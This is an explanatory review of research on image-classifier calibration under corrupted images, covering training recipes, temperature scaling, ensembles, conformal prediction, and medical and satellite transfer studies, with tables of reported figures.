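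These targets should make the newer ResNet-50 less confident, but other changes could have the opposite effect. The newer recipe trains for over six times as long and cuts weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.00002, and Guo and colleagues found that stronger weight decay reduced overconfidence. PyTorch publishes accuracy for both checkpoints but not confidence, and none of the surveys above compares the pair on the same corrupted images. The two probably differ in confidence, but we don't know by how much or, on severe corruption, which one is more confident.

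The accuracy figures would be a poor guide to that difference. The developers added the changes one at a time and recorded the gain from each, though they warn that this simplifies the real process. Label smoothing, mixup and CutMix, which affect the training targets most directly, together contributed 0.7 of the 4.7 points gained, while longer training contributed 1.8.

### Adversarial training

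Adversarial training teaches a network to correctly label images that have been attacked, meaning altered to make it misclassify them, and recomputes the attacks as the network's weights change. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) tested how this affects confidence. The study compared 71 adversarially trained checkpoints from RobustBench, a public ranking of attack-resistant networks, with ordinarily trained networks of the same architectures. Most were ResNets or Wide ResNets for small CIFAR pictures.

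On CIFAR-10-C at severity 4, the adversarially trained networks were generally much less overconfident across the corruption types than their counterparts without adversarial training. Grabinski and colleagues report the same trend at the other severities. Each pair shares an architecture, so the difference comes from training.

However, they define overconfidence as the average confidence of wrong predictions, not as confidence minus accuracy. The hypothetical numbers below show how the two measures can conflict.

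| Training | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 0.97 | 0.80 | +0.14 |
| Adversarial | 80% | 0.75 | 0.45 | −0.11 |

The second network scores far better on Grabinski and colleagues' measure, but its confidence is nearly as far from its accuracy as the first network's, in the opposite direction. They acknowledge that adversarially trained networks were consistently less overconfident but not always better calibrated, especially on clean images.

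Their ECE figures don't settle the question. They report a mean ECE of 0.67 for the ordinary networks on clean CIFAR-10 images, but most of those networks were highly confident and between 87% and 96% accurate. ECE as usually defined has to be small when confidence and accuracy are both that high, so these figures must measure something else or contain an error.

Part of the drop in confidence may also reflect lower accuracy. On ImageNet, the ordinary ResNet-50 classified 76.1% of clean images correctly, compared with 53.8%, 62.4% and 63.9% for three adversarially trained versions. A calibrated network that lost 14 points of accuracy would also lose 14 points of average confidence. In addition, some of the adversarially trained networks had extra training data and their counterparts had none, so the attacks were not the only difference between the recipes.

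Low confidence helps catch errors only if it falls mostly on wrong predictions. On corrupted images, the adversarially trained networks tended to separate right from wrong predictions better, but they did worse under changes to an image's colors or tones, such as fog, brightness, contrast and saturation. Elsewhere, Grabinski and colleagues describe the two groups as equally good at detecting errors under common corruptions, so any overall advantage is probably small.

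### Pooling and activation in adversarially trained networks

A few of the 71 networks also had unusual components. One, an 18-layer ResNet, used frequency low cut pooling, which removes fine detail from feature maps before shrinking them. This is meant to prevent aliasing, in which patterns too fine for the smaller grid turn into false coarse patterns. Another, a 28-layer Wide ResNet, had an activation function whose shape was learned during training.

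The table gives the ranking score (AUROC) for separating correct from incorrect predictions on CIFAR-10. The gradient attack takes many small steps, and the random attack alters the image by trial and error until the predicted label changes.

| Network | Clean | Gradient attack | Random attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer ResNet, ordinary training | 0.896 | 0.094 | 0.835 |
| Same, adversarial, standard pooling | 0.852 | 0.959 | 0.973 |
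| Same, adversarial, low cut pooling | 0.890 | 0.983 | 0.992 |
| 28-layer Wide ResNet, ordinary training | 0.933 | 0.278 | 0.908 |
| Same, adversarial, ReLU | 0.885 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| Same, adversarial, learned activation | 0.897 | 0.976 | 0.988 |

Under the gradient attack, the ordinary 18-layer ResNet was almost always more confident in its wrong predictions than in its right ones. Adversarial training reversed this, raising the score from 0.094 to 0.959, and the new pooling added only 0.024. Grabinski and colleagues call the effect of both components on CIFAR-10-C marginal.

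Even these small differences may not be caused by the components. The two adversarially trained 18-layer networks came from different research groups with different recipes, as did the two Wide ResNets. Only one RobustBench network used an activation other than ReLU, which Grabinski and colleagues call a sparse basis for conclusions.

Two other designs had a clearer effect on confidence. One normalized its features and the weights of its last layer, and the other averaged three ResNet-50s. Both had unusually low confidence with ordinary and adversarial training, which suggests that the design was responsible. The normalized network's low confidence fits the account that confidence depends on feature size and alignment, since normalization prevents large features from producing large logits. Neither design was well calibrated, because confidence was low in correct predictions and comparatively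 high in wrong ones. With ordinary training, the normalized network was only 76% accurate on clean images, so poor learning may explain part of its low confidence.

### Mixed images

Mixup affects calibration less predictably than label smoothing does, because the amount of softening varies from image to image. A setting called α controls how evenly images are blended. A small α leaves most images nearly pure, while a larger one makes even blends more common. *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (2025) varied α for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and found calibration highly sensitive to it. The paper treats underconfidence as the main danger and describes a trade-off between accuracy and calibration.

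*Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) shows how much mixup's results depend on the data. The table gives ECE on clean images for two networks trained with mixup, before and after temperature scaling. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Dataset | ResNet-50, before | ResNet-50, after | ResNet-101, before | ResNet-101, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.029 | 0.014 | 0.069 | 0.012 |
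| CIFAR-100 | 0.087 | 0.021 | 0.089 | 0.037 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.024 | 0.020 |

On CIFAR-10, the deeper network's ECE was more than twice the shallower one's before temperature scaling and slightly lower afterwards. Comparing the two architectures without this correction would mostly have measured a difference in logit scale. On Tiny-ImageNet, neither network had much miscalibration to correct.

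Corrupted images provide a stricter test in *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025). This study kept the architecture fixed, an 18-layer ResNet, and trained it with three versions of mixup. It then repeated the training with an added method that prepares a network for the worst data within a set distance of its training data. The largest changes came with NoisyMix, which combines mixup with added noise:

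| Test images | ECE, NoisyMix | ECE, with the added method | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.208 | 0.078 | +0.25 points |
| CIFAR-100-C | 0.219 | 0.130 | −0.14 points |

The gain in accuracy on CIFAR-10-C is far too small to explain a 0.13 fall in ECE, so nearly all of the improvement must come from changes in confidence. This is unusually direct evidence that training can change confidence on corrupted images while architecture and accuracy stay almost the same. However, ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so the added method could have lowered confidence that was too high or raised confidence that was too low. Underconfidence is quite possible after mixup. In the same study, stronger mixing could greatly increase calibration error, while accuracy on corrupted images varied irregularly with mixing strength.

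If soft targets cause the problem, mixing images without softening the targets might avoid it. *InstructMixup* (2026) edits the most important patches of a training image and keeps the original label unsoftened. On ImageNet, it lowered top-1 error by 2.47 points on clean images and improved on the baseline by 5.48 points under Gaussian noise. On clean CIFAR-100 images, its ECE was 0.028, the lowest of the mixing methods compared.

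The paper attributes that low ECE to the unsoftened labels. But its training images also differ from those of the other methods, and the baseline figures come from an earlier publication. A cleaner test would train the same network twice on the same edited images, once with softened labels and once with unsoftened ones. The paper reports accuracy on noisy images but calibration only on clean ones, so its results don't show how confident the network is on noisy images.

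### AugMix and Gaussian noise

AugMix and Gaussian noise consistency change the training images but not the labels. AugMix applies random chains of simple operations, such as rotation, shearing and changes in tone, and blends the results. An extra loss term penalizes differences between the network's predictions for the original and the altered copies.

*Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) does something similar with noise. For each training image x, it draws a noise strength at random, adds Gaussian noise of that strength to make x′, and minimizes

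loss = cross-entropy on x + λ × KL(p(x), p(x′))

Here p is the set of softmax probabilities, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, and λ is the weight of the second term. The noise strength varies so that the network doesn't just memorize one level.

The second term rewards equal confidence on clean and noisy images. If the network is 95% confident in "dog" for the clean image, the loss is lower when it is also 95% confident in "dog" for the noisy one. So any improvement in calibration should come from the network classifying noisy images more accurately, not from it becoming less confident.

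Results for a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C can be used to check this. The calibration error here is the root mean square of the difference between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so it is never smaller than ECE. The tests exclude Gaussian noise because one of the methods trains on it.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, noise | Calibration error, noise | Accuracy, all corruptions | Calibration error, all corruptions |
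|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.9% | 59.5% | 0.326 | 75.2% | 0.207 |
| AugMix | 94.6% | 82.4% | 0.066 | 87.9% | 0.025 |
| Noise consistency | 93.0% | 90.0% | 0.065 | 85.1% | 0.106 |
| Both | 94.4% | 90.9% | 0.025 | 90.0% | 0.026 |

The same DenseNet architecture can have a calibration error of 0.326 or 0.025 on noisy images, depending on its training. The two versions differ by only half a point in clean accuracy, which is too little to indicate the difference in calibration.

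We can estimate how much of each improvement came from accuracy by comparing upper limits on mean confidence. Mean confidence cannot exceed accuracy plus calibration error, and it is close to that limit if the network is overconfident by similar amounts throughout. Over all corruptions, the limit is 95.9% for standard training, 95.7% for noise consistency and 90.4% for AugMix.

On that assumption, noise consistency left confidence on corrupted images almost unchanged. It raised accuracy by 9.9 points and lowered calibration error by 10.1, so better accuracy explains nearly all of the improvement in calibration. AugMix raised accuracy by 12.7 points and lowered calibration error by 18.2, so at least 5.5 points of that reduction must have come from lower confidence.

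The distinction matters when training hasn't prepared a network for a corruption. Noise consistency helped most on impulse, shot and speckle noise, which resemble the Gaussian noise used in training. Its calibration error across all corruptions was about four times AugMix's, probably because it improved accuracy less on blur, weather and digital damage while confidence stayed high. Geirhos and colleagues had already found that training on one kind of noise may not help with another.

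A fair comparison has to tune every method's settings, since they affect the result. In *Navigating Noise*, Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues (2023) tuned how strongly and how often they applied a wide range of methods, including AugMix, mixup, label smoothing, Gaussian noise and dropout, which switches off random units during training. They tested the networks on familiar and shifted data. In vision tasks, AugMix and ordinary random cropping and flipping were the most consistently effective. Combining methods could help further, but it was difficult to get the best accuracy and the best calibration from the same settings.

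## Attempts to correct confidence after training

Most people who download a network can't retrain it, but they can adjust its confidence. These adjustments also help explain why networks differ. Suppose two networks have the same accuracy but different confidence on corrupted images. If fitting a temperature for each network on clean images removes the difference, the two differed only in the overall scale of their logits. If the difference remains, their logits respond differently to corruption.

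Each of the hypothetical networks below correctly classifies 80% of clean images and 40% of corrupted ones. The lead is the amount by which the top logit exceeds each of the other 999.

| Network | Lead, clean | Lead, corrupted | Confidence on corrupted images, uncorrected | Fitted temperature | Confidence on corrupted images, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 10 | 0.96 | 1.45 | 0.50 |
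| Second | 9 | 7.5 | 0.64 | 1.09 | 0.50 |
| Third | 12 | 8 | 0.75 | 1.45 | 0.20 |

The first two networks look very different before correction and identical afterwards, because the second network's logits are the first's multiplied by three-quarters. The second and third look fairly similar before correction, but corruption removes a sixth of one network's lead and a third of the other's, and no temperature fitted on clean images can remove that difference. After correction, all three are perfectly calibrated on clean images, but on corrupted images two are overconfident and one is underconfident.

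### Why a clean temperature may not fit corrupted images

Temperature scaling normally uses the temperature T with the lowest negative log-likelihood on a calibration set of labelled images that the network did not train on. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that there is a single best T if the network makes at least one mistake on these images. If it makes none, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, which pushes every confidence towards 1. Temperature scaling can therefore make overconfidence worse when the calibration set is so small that the network makes no mistakes on it.

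At the best temperature T, the network's average loss equals the average per-image entropy of its predictions (measured with natural logarithms), which is the loss it would have if its probabilities were correct. Raising T always raises the entropy, so fitting T means adjusting the entropy until it matches the actual loss. Corruption increases the loss, so the T fitted on clean images remains the best one only if corruption increases the entropy by the same amount, which the fitting procedure doesn't ensure.

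Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, showed that a difference in the proportion of errors alone can make a fitted temperature work poorly on other images. They took clean ImageNet photographs on which a ResNet-152 made about 0.27 errors for every correct prediction, and selected subsets with higher or lower ratios. A temperature fitted on a subset worked well on other clean images only if the subset's ratio was close to the original. Corruption also raises this ratio, so it should require a different temperature even if it has no other effect.

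But the error ratio can't be the whole explanation. The first and third networks in the table make the same number of errors on corrupted images, yet the first needs a temperature of 1.54 on them and the third needs 1.23.

Zou and colleagues fit a second temperature on a set with ten errors for every correct prediction, then mix this stronger correction with the ordinary one. The ordinary correction's weight is the network's mean confidence on the new images divided by its mean confidence on clean ones. They report that this generally improved calibration on shifted data without harming it on clean data. But the rule relies on confidence falling when images get harder. With the uncorrected confidences of the invented networks, the stronger correction would get a weight of only 4% for the first network and about 25% for the third, although the first is the overconfident one.

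### Temperature scaling and ensembles under corruption

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado et al., 2019), the standard reference on how such corrections perform under corruption, tested a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using 16 corruption types at five severities. With temperature scaling, expected calibration error was low under mild corruption and rose significantly as the images got worse, but it was still much lower than with no correction.

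Ensembles had better accuracy and ECE under heavier corruption. Each ensemble averaged the probabilities of ten networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Doubling the number of filters in a single network brought no improvement at medium or high severity, so the advantage did not come simply from having more parameters. Five networks gave most of the benefit.

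An ensemble can lower its confidence on a corrupted image even if none of its members do. Suppose that ten networks all label a clean photograph "dog" with a confidence of 0.9, so their average is also 0.9. On a noisy copy, four still label it "dog", three "cat" and three "bear", each with a confidence of 0.9. The average probability of "dog" is now between 0.36 and 0.42. A fixed temperature could not produce this drop, because each network is equally confident on both images.

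This is probably why ensembles help, and it suggests that chance in training affects which confident errors a network makes. If every ResNet-50 trained with one recipe made the same errors with the same confidence, averaging their predictions would change nothing. But the benefit of ensembles doesn't show that the amount of overconfidence varies between training runs, because the members could all be equally overconfident and disagree only about the class.

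Ovadia and colleagues also found that a method's results on clean images could be a poor guide to its results on altered ones. On handwritten digits, a small LeNet trained to learn a range of plausible values for each weight had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images, but the best Brier score when the digits were substantially rotated or moved. Nearly every method except leaving the network uncorrected also beat temperature scaling on these altered digits.

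### When correction removes useful underconfidence

The networks tested in 2019 were already overconfident, so lowering their confidence helped at least a little on corrupted images. Hekler and colleagues found in 2025 that correction could do harm when a network started out underconfident. They fitted temperature scaling and three more flexible methods on a tenth of ImageNet's clean validation images, then tested them on the remaining images and corrupted versions of them.

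On clean images, temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 and ViT's from 0.038 to 0.021. Nearly all of the initial gap between the two came from the scale of ConvNeXt's logits. Temperature scaling barely changed Swin's calibration on clean or shifted images, so its miscalibration must have had another form. Swin may have been overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others, which a single temperature can't fix.

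Correction still helped the newer networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) at severities 1 and 2. The benefit shrank at higher severities, and for EVA it reversed. With temperature scaling, EVA's ECE was higher than without correction, by 0.018 at severity 4 and 0.034 at severity 5. The three more flexible methods also worsened EVA's calibration at both severities.

The reason is that correcting EVA's initial underconfidence raises confidence on every image, including the badly corrupted ones. Take the earlier example of a network that starts 9 points underconfident. If a correction adds 9 points of confidence throughout, its gaps are:

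| Accuracy lost | Gap, uncorrected | Gap, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9 | 0 |
| 10 | −6.5 | +2.5 |
| 18 | −4.5 | +4.5 |
| 36 | 0 | +9 |
| 50 | +3.5 | +12.5 |

The correction helps until the network has lost 18 points of accuracy, then does harm. Real temperature scaling would not add the same amount everywhere, but it would go from helping to harming in the same way.

Correction started to hurt at different points for different networks. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of ordinary photographs, correction greatly improved ConvNeXt but already made EVA worse. On the much harder ImageNet-A, it made ConvNeXt worse too. ResNet and ViT, which were overconfident from the start, improved on both sets.

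Even after correction, the newer networks had lower ECE than the older ones on these two sets. The correction had largely removed the differences in initial calibration, so those differences can't explain the advantage. The newer networks may respond better to unfamiliar images, or they may just have lost less accuracy on them.

### Less trust in unfamiliar images

A single temperature treats a clean photograph and a ruined one alike. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, propose a correction that depends on how unusual each image looks to the network. It works in four steps:

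1. Measure how far the image's features are from the average features of the training images, at several layers. Directions in which training features vary a lot count for less.
2. Turn this distance into a trust value t between 0 and 1. A very small network does this, and its design guarantees that t never rises with distance and approaches 0 for extreme distances.
3. Mix the network's rescaled logits with its average logits over the training images, giving them weights of t and 1 − t.
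4. Shrink each logit according to how uncertain it is, then apply softmax.

When trust is near zero, the prediction no longer depends on the image, so the method by design does something like reverting to the optimal constant solution. It can be fitted without corrupted images because clean images also vary in how unusual they are. Removing the most unusual clean images from the fitting set typically hurt performance more than removing the same number at random.

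The researchers trained a WideResNet and a VGG16 on each of the two CIFAR datasets, and downloaded a ResNet-152 and a ViT-B/16 for ImageNet from PyTorch's library. The table gives ECE for five of the six combinations:

| Network and data | Clean, uncorrected | Clean, temperature | Severity 5, uncorrected | Severity 5, temperature | Severity 5, TrustMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.032 | 0.009 | 0.253 | 0.181 | 0.164 |
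| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 0.114 | 0.024 | 0.332 | 0.185 | 0.173 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.063 | 0.041 | 0.288 | 0.225 | 0.192 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.132 | 0.035 | 0.040 | 0.183 | 0.069 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.058 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.101 | 0.021 |

On the CIFAR datasets, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error at severity 5, but by less than half. TrustMix had a slightly lower ECE in all three cases, although with three runs each, the differences were mostly within the margin of error. On ImageNet, temperature scaling made both networks' calibration much worse at severity 5, as it had with EVA.

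Ziomek and colleagues report that, on corrupted ImageNet images, ResNet-152 had an ECE of 0.069 with TrustMix and 0.040 without correction, a difference larger than the margin of error. This contradicts their claim that TrustMix had the lowest ECE on corrupted images, or tied for it, on every dataset and architecture. For ViT-B/16, TrustMix and no correction were tied. The better argument for TrustMix on ImageNet is that it lowered ECE on clean images, to 0.017 for ResNet-152 and 0.018 for ViT-B/16, and did far less harm than temperature scaling on corrupted ones.

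TrustMix did not improve the probabilities in every respect. Its negative log-likelihood at severity 5 was slightly worse than temperature scaling's in all five rows, and for ResNet-152 it was also worse than with no correction (3.67 against 3.49). Replacing feature distance with a score calculated from the logits raised ResNet-152's ECE at severity 5 from 0.069 to 0.103 but hardly changed ViT-B/16's.

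On ImageNet, the network's own probabilities had a better likelihood than the fallback prediction, a constant that ignores the image, even for the most unusual corrupted images. So a network that reverted completely to that constant at severity 5 would discard useful information.

In the ImageNet rows, temperature scaling also helps separate differences in logit scale from differences in how networks respond to corruption. On clean images, the ECEs of ResNet-152 and ViT-B/16 differed by 0.074 before scaling and by 0.001 afterwards, so the original difference was almost entirely due to logit scale. At severity 5, the difference grew from 0.012 before scaling to 0.082 afterwards, because the networks' different logit scales had hidden a difference in how they responded to corruption. Part of that difference could be due to accuracy.

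Architecture alone doesn't easily explain these results either. The uncorrected ViT-B/16's ECE fell under corruption here but rose in Hekler and colleagues' survey, which used a checkpoint with extra pretraining. Among ResNets, ResNet-152's ECE fell by more than two-thirds, while that of the survey's ResNet-50 rose. The most likely explanation is that ResNet-152 started out underconfident. PyTorch's newer ResNet-152 weights, which were trained with softened targets, would fit that explanation, but the paper doesn't specify which weights it used.

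### Empty prediction sets

A classifier can also express uncertainty by giving the user a short list of possible classes instead of one class and a confidence. Conformal prediction chooses the length of the list so that the list contains the correct class at a set rate, such as 90%. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Predicted Class Correction*, use a simple version. They score each labelled clean image as 1 minus the softmax probability of the correct class, then choose a threshold q so that about 90% of the scores are at or below it. For a new image, the list includes every class with a probability of at least 1 − q.

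The 90% rate holds only if the new images come from the same source as the labelled ones. Octadion and colleagues set the threshold using clean images and tested it on ImageNet-C. Coverage is the share of lists that contain the correct class. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the share of images whose list had at least one class but not the correct one.

| Corruption at severity 5 | Coverage | Average list length | Empty lists | Not empty, but wrong |
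|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.746 | 1.36 | 10% | 15% |
| JPEG compression | 0.522 | 1.31 | 18% | 29% |
| Elastic stretching | 0.264 | 1.42 | 16% | 57% |
| Defocus blur | 0.229 | 0.76 | 50% | 27% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.096 | 0.64 | 55% | 36% |
| Contrast | 0.053 | 0.32 | 76% | 19% |

With this score, an empty list means that even the top class had a probability below 1 − q. In the main experiment on clean images, q was 0.9657, so the top probability would have to be below about 0.034. The cutoff depends on the network and the calibration images, so that number may not apply to the corrupted images. Either way, an empty list is a sign of low confidence. On the low-contrast images, coverage collapsed mostly because the network gave no class enough probability to be included.

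Coverage was similar for elastic stretching and defocus blur, but blur produced three times as many empty lists. With stretched images, a wrong class more often passed the threshold. So the same network can respond to one kind of damage mainly by losing confidence and to another mainly by making errors that pass the threshold. A list that isn't empty doesn't necessarily mean the network is overconfident, though, because a class with a modest probability can pass a low threshold.

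## Medical, satellite and vision-language tests

Nearly all the results so far come from ImageNet or CIFAR pictures. Many users take a network trained on ImageNet, replace its last layer, and train it further on their own images, such as X-rays or satellite photographs. If confidence depended mainly on architecture, the networks best calibrated on ImageNet would usually be best calibrated on these images too.

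### Medical images after retraining

Hekler and colleagues retrained ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and BEiT on four medical datasets:

| Images | Number | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 780 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays of children | 5,586 | 2 |
| Skin lesions | 10,015 | 7 |
| Retinal scans | 109,309 | 4 |

They first trained only the new last layer, then the whole network, with lower learning rates for the early layers. They chose the settings that gave the best accuracy, without considering calibration.

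ResNet and ConvNeXt, the two convolutional networks, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four datasets. On clean ImageNet photographs, however, the transformer ViT had less than half the ECE of ConvNeXt, so the calibration ranking of these two models was reversed.

Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolution suits medical images because the signs of disease are often small local patterns, and because edge and texture filters learned on ImageNet transfer well. They did not test this explanation. Architecture fits the results better than the amount of pretraining does. In the ImageNet tests, ResNet-50 was the only one of the four without extra pretraining. Architecture is therefore a plausible cause, but the evidence is limited to two networks of each type and one retraining procedure.

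The researchers then corrupted the skin images in 15 ways at five severities. Some corruptions were general, such as noise and blur, and others imitated flaws in clinical images, such as black corners or characters on the picture. ECE rose along with the error rate for all four architectures, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, whose ECE had fallen on ImageNet-C. BEiT's accuracy and calibration deteriorated least, but ConvNeXt still had the highest accuracy and the lowest ECE.

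Hekler and colleagues conclude that the falling ECE on ImageNet-C came from training, particularly extensive pretraining on similar images. Their case for training in general is convincing. ConvNeXt and BEiT no longer showed this fall after retraining, though their architectures hadn't changed, so architecture alone can't produce it. The evidence for pretraining specifically is weaker, because the retrained networks still started from pretrained weights and several other things had changed.

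If retraining removed the initial underconfidence of ConvNeXt and BEiT, their expected calibration error (ECE) would rise under corruption even if their confidence responded to it exactly as before.

The number of classes changed too. If the top logit is 4 above all the others, confidence is about 0.05 with 1,000 classes but 0.90 with seven. A network's logits can therefore respond to noise in the same way on two tasks and produce very different confidence. A classifier with few classes isn't necessarily overconfident, though, because training on the new task also adjusts the size of the logits.

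### Satellite images under cloud, noise and blur

*Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models and Their Sensitivity to Distribution Shifts* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) kept more of the training fixed. It compared 16 encoders, which are networks without their last layer. Eight had learned from satellite or aerial images, seven had learned from ordinary photographs, and one was a baseline with random filters. The researchers froze every encoder and used the same procedure to train a new linear layer on top of it for each of four satellite datasets with 10 to 45 classes.

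They then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur. The table gives ECE, averaged over the four datasets, for the encoders trained on ordinary photographs and for two of the satellite encoders.

| Encoder | Clean | Cloud, severity 3 | Noise, severity 3 | Motion blur, severity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.039 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.030 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.044 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
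| ConvNeXt-L | 0.048 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.064 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.024 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| ViT-L/16 | 0.020 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Panopticon (satellite) | 0.023 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Clay (satellite) | 0.025 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

Almost every encoder became overconfident, and more so as severity rose. At severity 3, average accuracy over all 16 encoders fell from 84% on clean images to 34% under cloud, 15% under noise and 66% under blur. MobileNetV3 and ResNet-50 had similar ECEs throughout, despite their difference in size.

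The best-calibrated encoder depended on the corruption. Swin-Tiny had the highest ECE of all 16 on clean images and the lowest under cloud and noise, but it ranked in the middle under motion blur, where ViT-L/16 had the lowest. Swin-Tiny probably did well under cloud and noise partly because it was underconfident on clean images. A temperature fitted on clean images raised its ECE under cloud by 0.069, which suggests that the correction made it more confident. Its corrected ECE would then be about 0.16, still the lowest of the 16, so something else must explain the rest of its advantage, perhaps a smaller loss of accuracy.

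Lehmann and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure how well clean rankings carried over. It is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order. Sixteen encoders make 120 pairs, and two unrelated rankings would put about 60 of them in the same order.

For accuracy, τ between the clean ranking and the ranking under cloud at severity 3 was 0.39, so about 83 of the 120 pairs of encoders kept their order. For ECE, τ was 0.07, or about 64 pairs. But accuracy rankings were not always more stable than ECE rankings. Under sensor noise, τ for accuracy was only 0.05 at severity 3 and −0.13 at severity 5. With only 16 encoders, each of these values is quite uncertain, but agreement with the clean rankings declined as severity increased for all three kinds of damage.

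The ECE ranking at cloud severity 3 agreed much better with the ranking at severity 5 (τ = 0.72) than the ranking on clean images did. So someone who expects heavy cloud would learn more from a test on moderately cloudy images than from one on clean images.

The amount of training data could also change how the encoders ranked, even without corruption. Lehmann and colleagues froze the encoders and trained only the new last layer, on either 1% or 75% of the available data. The rank correlation (τ) between the two settings was 0.75 for accuracy but 0.28 for calibration.

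### Features that barely move

On clean images, the satellite encoders and those trained on ordinary photographs had nearly the same average ECE, 0.034 and 0.038. Under corruption, the satellite encoders had a higher average at every severity of all three corruption types. Under cloud at severity 3, their average was 0.40, compared with 0.24 for the others.

Lehmann and colleagues looked for an explanation in the features, using centered kernel alignment. This measures how well the arrangement of a set of images in feature space survives corruption, where 1 means no change apart from rotation or rescaling. Near the last layer, it averaged about 0.82 for the satellite encoders and 0.61 for the others. The last layer calculates confidence from the features, so confidence is unlikely to fall much when the features hardly move. The satellite encoders also had a larger share of images whose features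 moved farther than the median and that were still misclassified with confidence above 0.9 (0.14 against 0.06).

Stable features hurt calibration only if they no longer support the correct answer. Panopticon was an exception to the pattern, with stable features but fewer confident errors than any other encoder. The satellite encoders also differed from the encoders for ordinary photographs in architecture, size and training recipe. Training for the photograph encoders often included blur and color changes, while training for many satellite encoders relied mostly on cropping, flipping and masking. The comparison therefore doesn't show that satellite images themselves caused the difference.

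### Medical encoders that still rank patients well

A doctor may care mainly about whether a classifier gives sick patients higher probabilities than healthy ones. *CRS-Bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared this ability with calibration for 15 frozen encoders on skin photographs, retinal photographs and chest X-rays. It measured the ability with an AUROC that compares images with and without a given diagnosis, unlike the AUROC in earlier sections, which compares right and wrong predictions.

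Corruption can damage a classifier's calibration without changing how well it ranks patients. For example, if corruption raises the logit for "disease" by 2 on every image, the patients stay in the same order and the AUROC doesn't change, but a predicted probability of 0.10 becomes 0.45.

The researchers applied blur, JPEG compression, lower contrast, noise and cropping at three severities. Across 43 combinations of encoder and dataset, the correlation between the loss of AUROC and the rise in ECE was 0.63, so one explains about 40% of the variation in the other. On skin photographs, the medical encoders MedGemma and MedSigLIP still ranked images well, but their ECE rose by 0.113 and 0.094. On retinal photographs, the ECE of another medical encoder, LLaVA-Med, rose by 0.128 on average and by 0.418 in the worst case.

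ECE rose by no more than 0.038 on chest X-rays, much less than on the other two datasets, but the figures are not directly comparable. The chest X-ray ECE is an average over 14 separate yes-or-no labels, while the other two datasets require a choice among several classes.

Even on clean images, whether encoders that ranked patients well were also well calibrated depended on the dataset. The rank correlation between the two was 0.76 for retinal photographs, −0.03 for skin images and −0.28 for chest X-rays. An encoder's calibration in one medical specialty is therefore a poor basis for choosing it in another.

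### An underconfident MobileNetV2

In the satellite study, the usual failure was overconfidence. In *Deep ensemble learning enables highly accurate classification of stored red blood cell*, Routt, Yang and colleagues (2023) found underconfidence on clean microscope images. They retrained four pretrained networks to sort red blood cells into seven shapes, then retrained them again with images from a second experiment added.

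| Network | Loss | Accuracy, first dataset | ECE, first dataset | Accuracy, second dataset | ECE, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darknet-19 | cross-entropy | 97.4% | 0.010 | 96.8% | 0.014 |
| MobileNetV2 | focal | 96.1% | 0.148 | 84.0% | 0.129 |
| ShuffleNet | focal | 97.4% | 0.118 | 96.4% | 0.166 |
| NASNet-Mobile | focal | 96.5% | 0.120 | 93.8% | 0.185 |

MobileNetV2 was underconfident on the first dataset at nearly all confidence levels above 0.5. It was right 96% of the time, but if it was underconfident at every level, its mean confidence was only about 81%. A user who sent every prediction with confidence below 0.9 to a human checker would probably have sent many correct ones.

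It would be easy to conclude that small networks for phones are cautious, since MobileNetV2, ShuffleNet and NASNet-Mobile all are. But those are also the three networks that Routt and colleagues trained with focal loss, which reduces the weight of images that a network already classifies well:

focal loss = −α × (1 − p)^γ × ln p

Here p is the probability of the correct class, and the researchers set α to 0.25 and γ to 2. Raising p from 0.80 to 0.99 lowers the usual cross-entropy loss by 0.213 but the focal loss by only 0.002. A network trained with focal loss therefore reduces its loss very little by enlarging its logits once it classifies an image correctly. Guo and colleagues blamed this enlargement for overconfidence. All four networks used the same weight decay, which probably restrained the logits more in these three.

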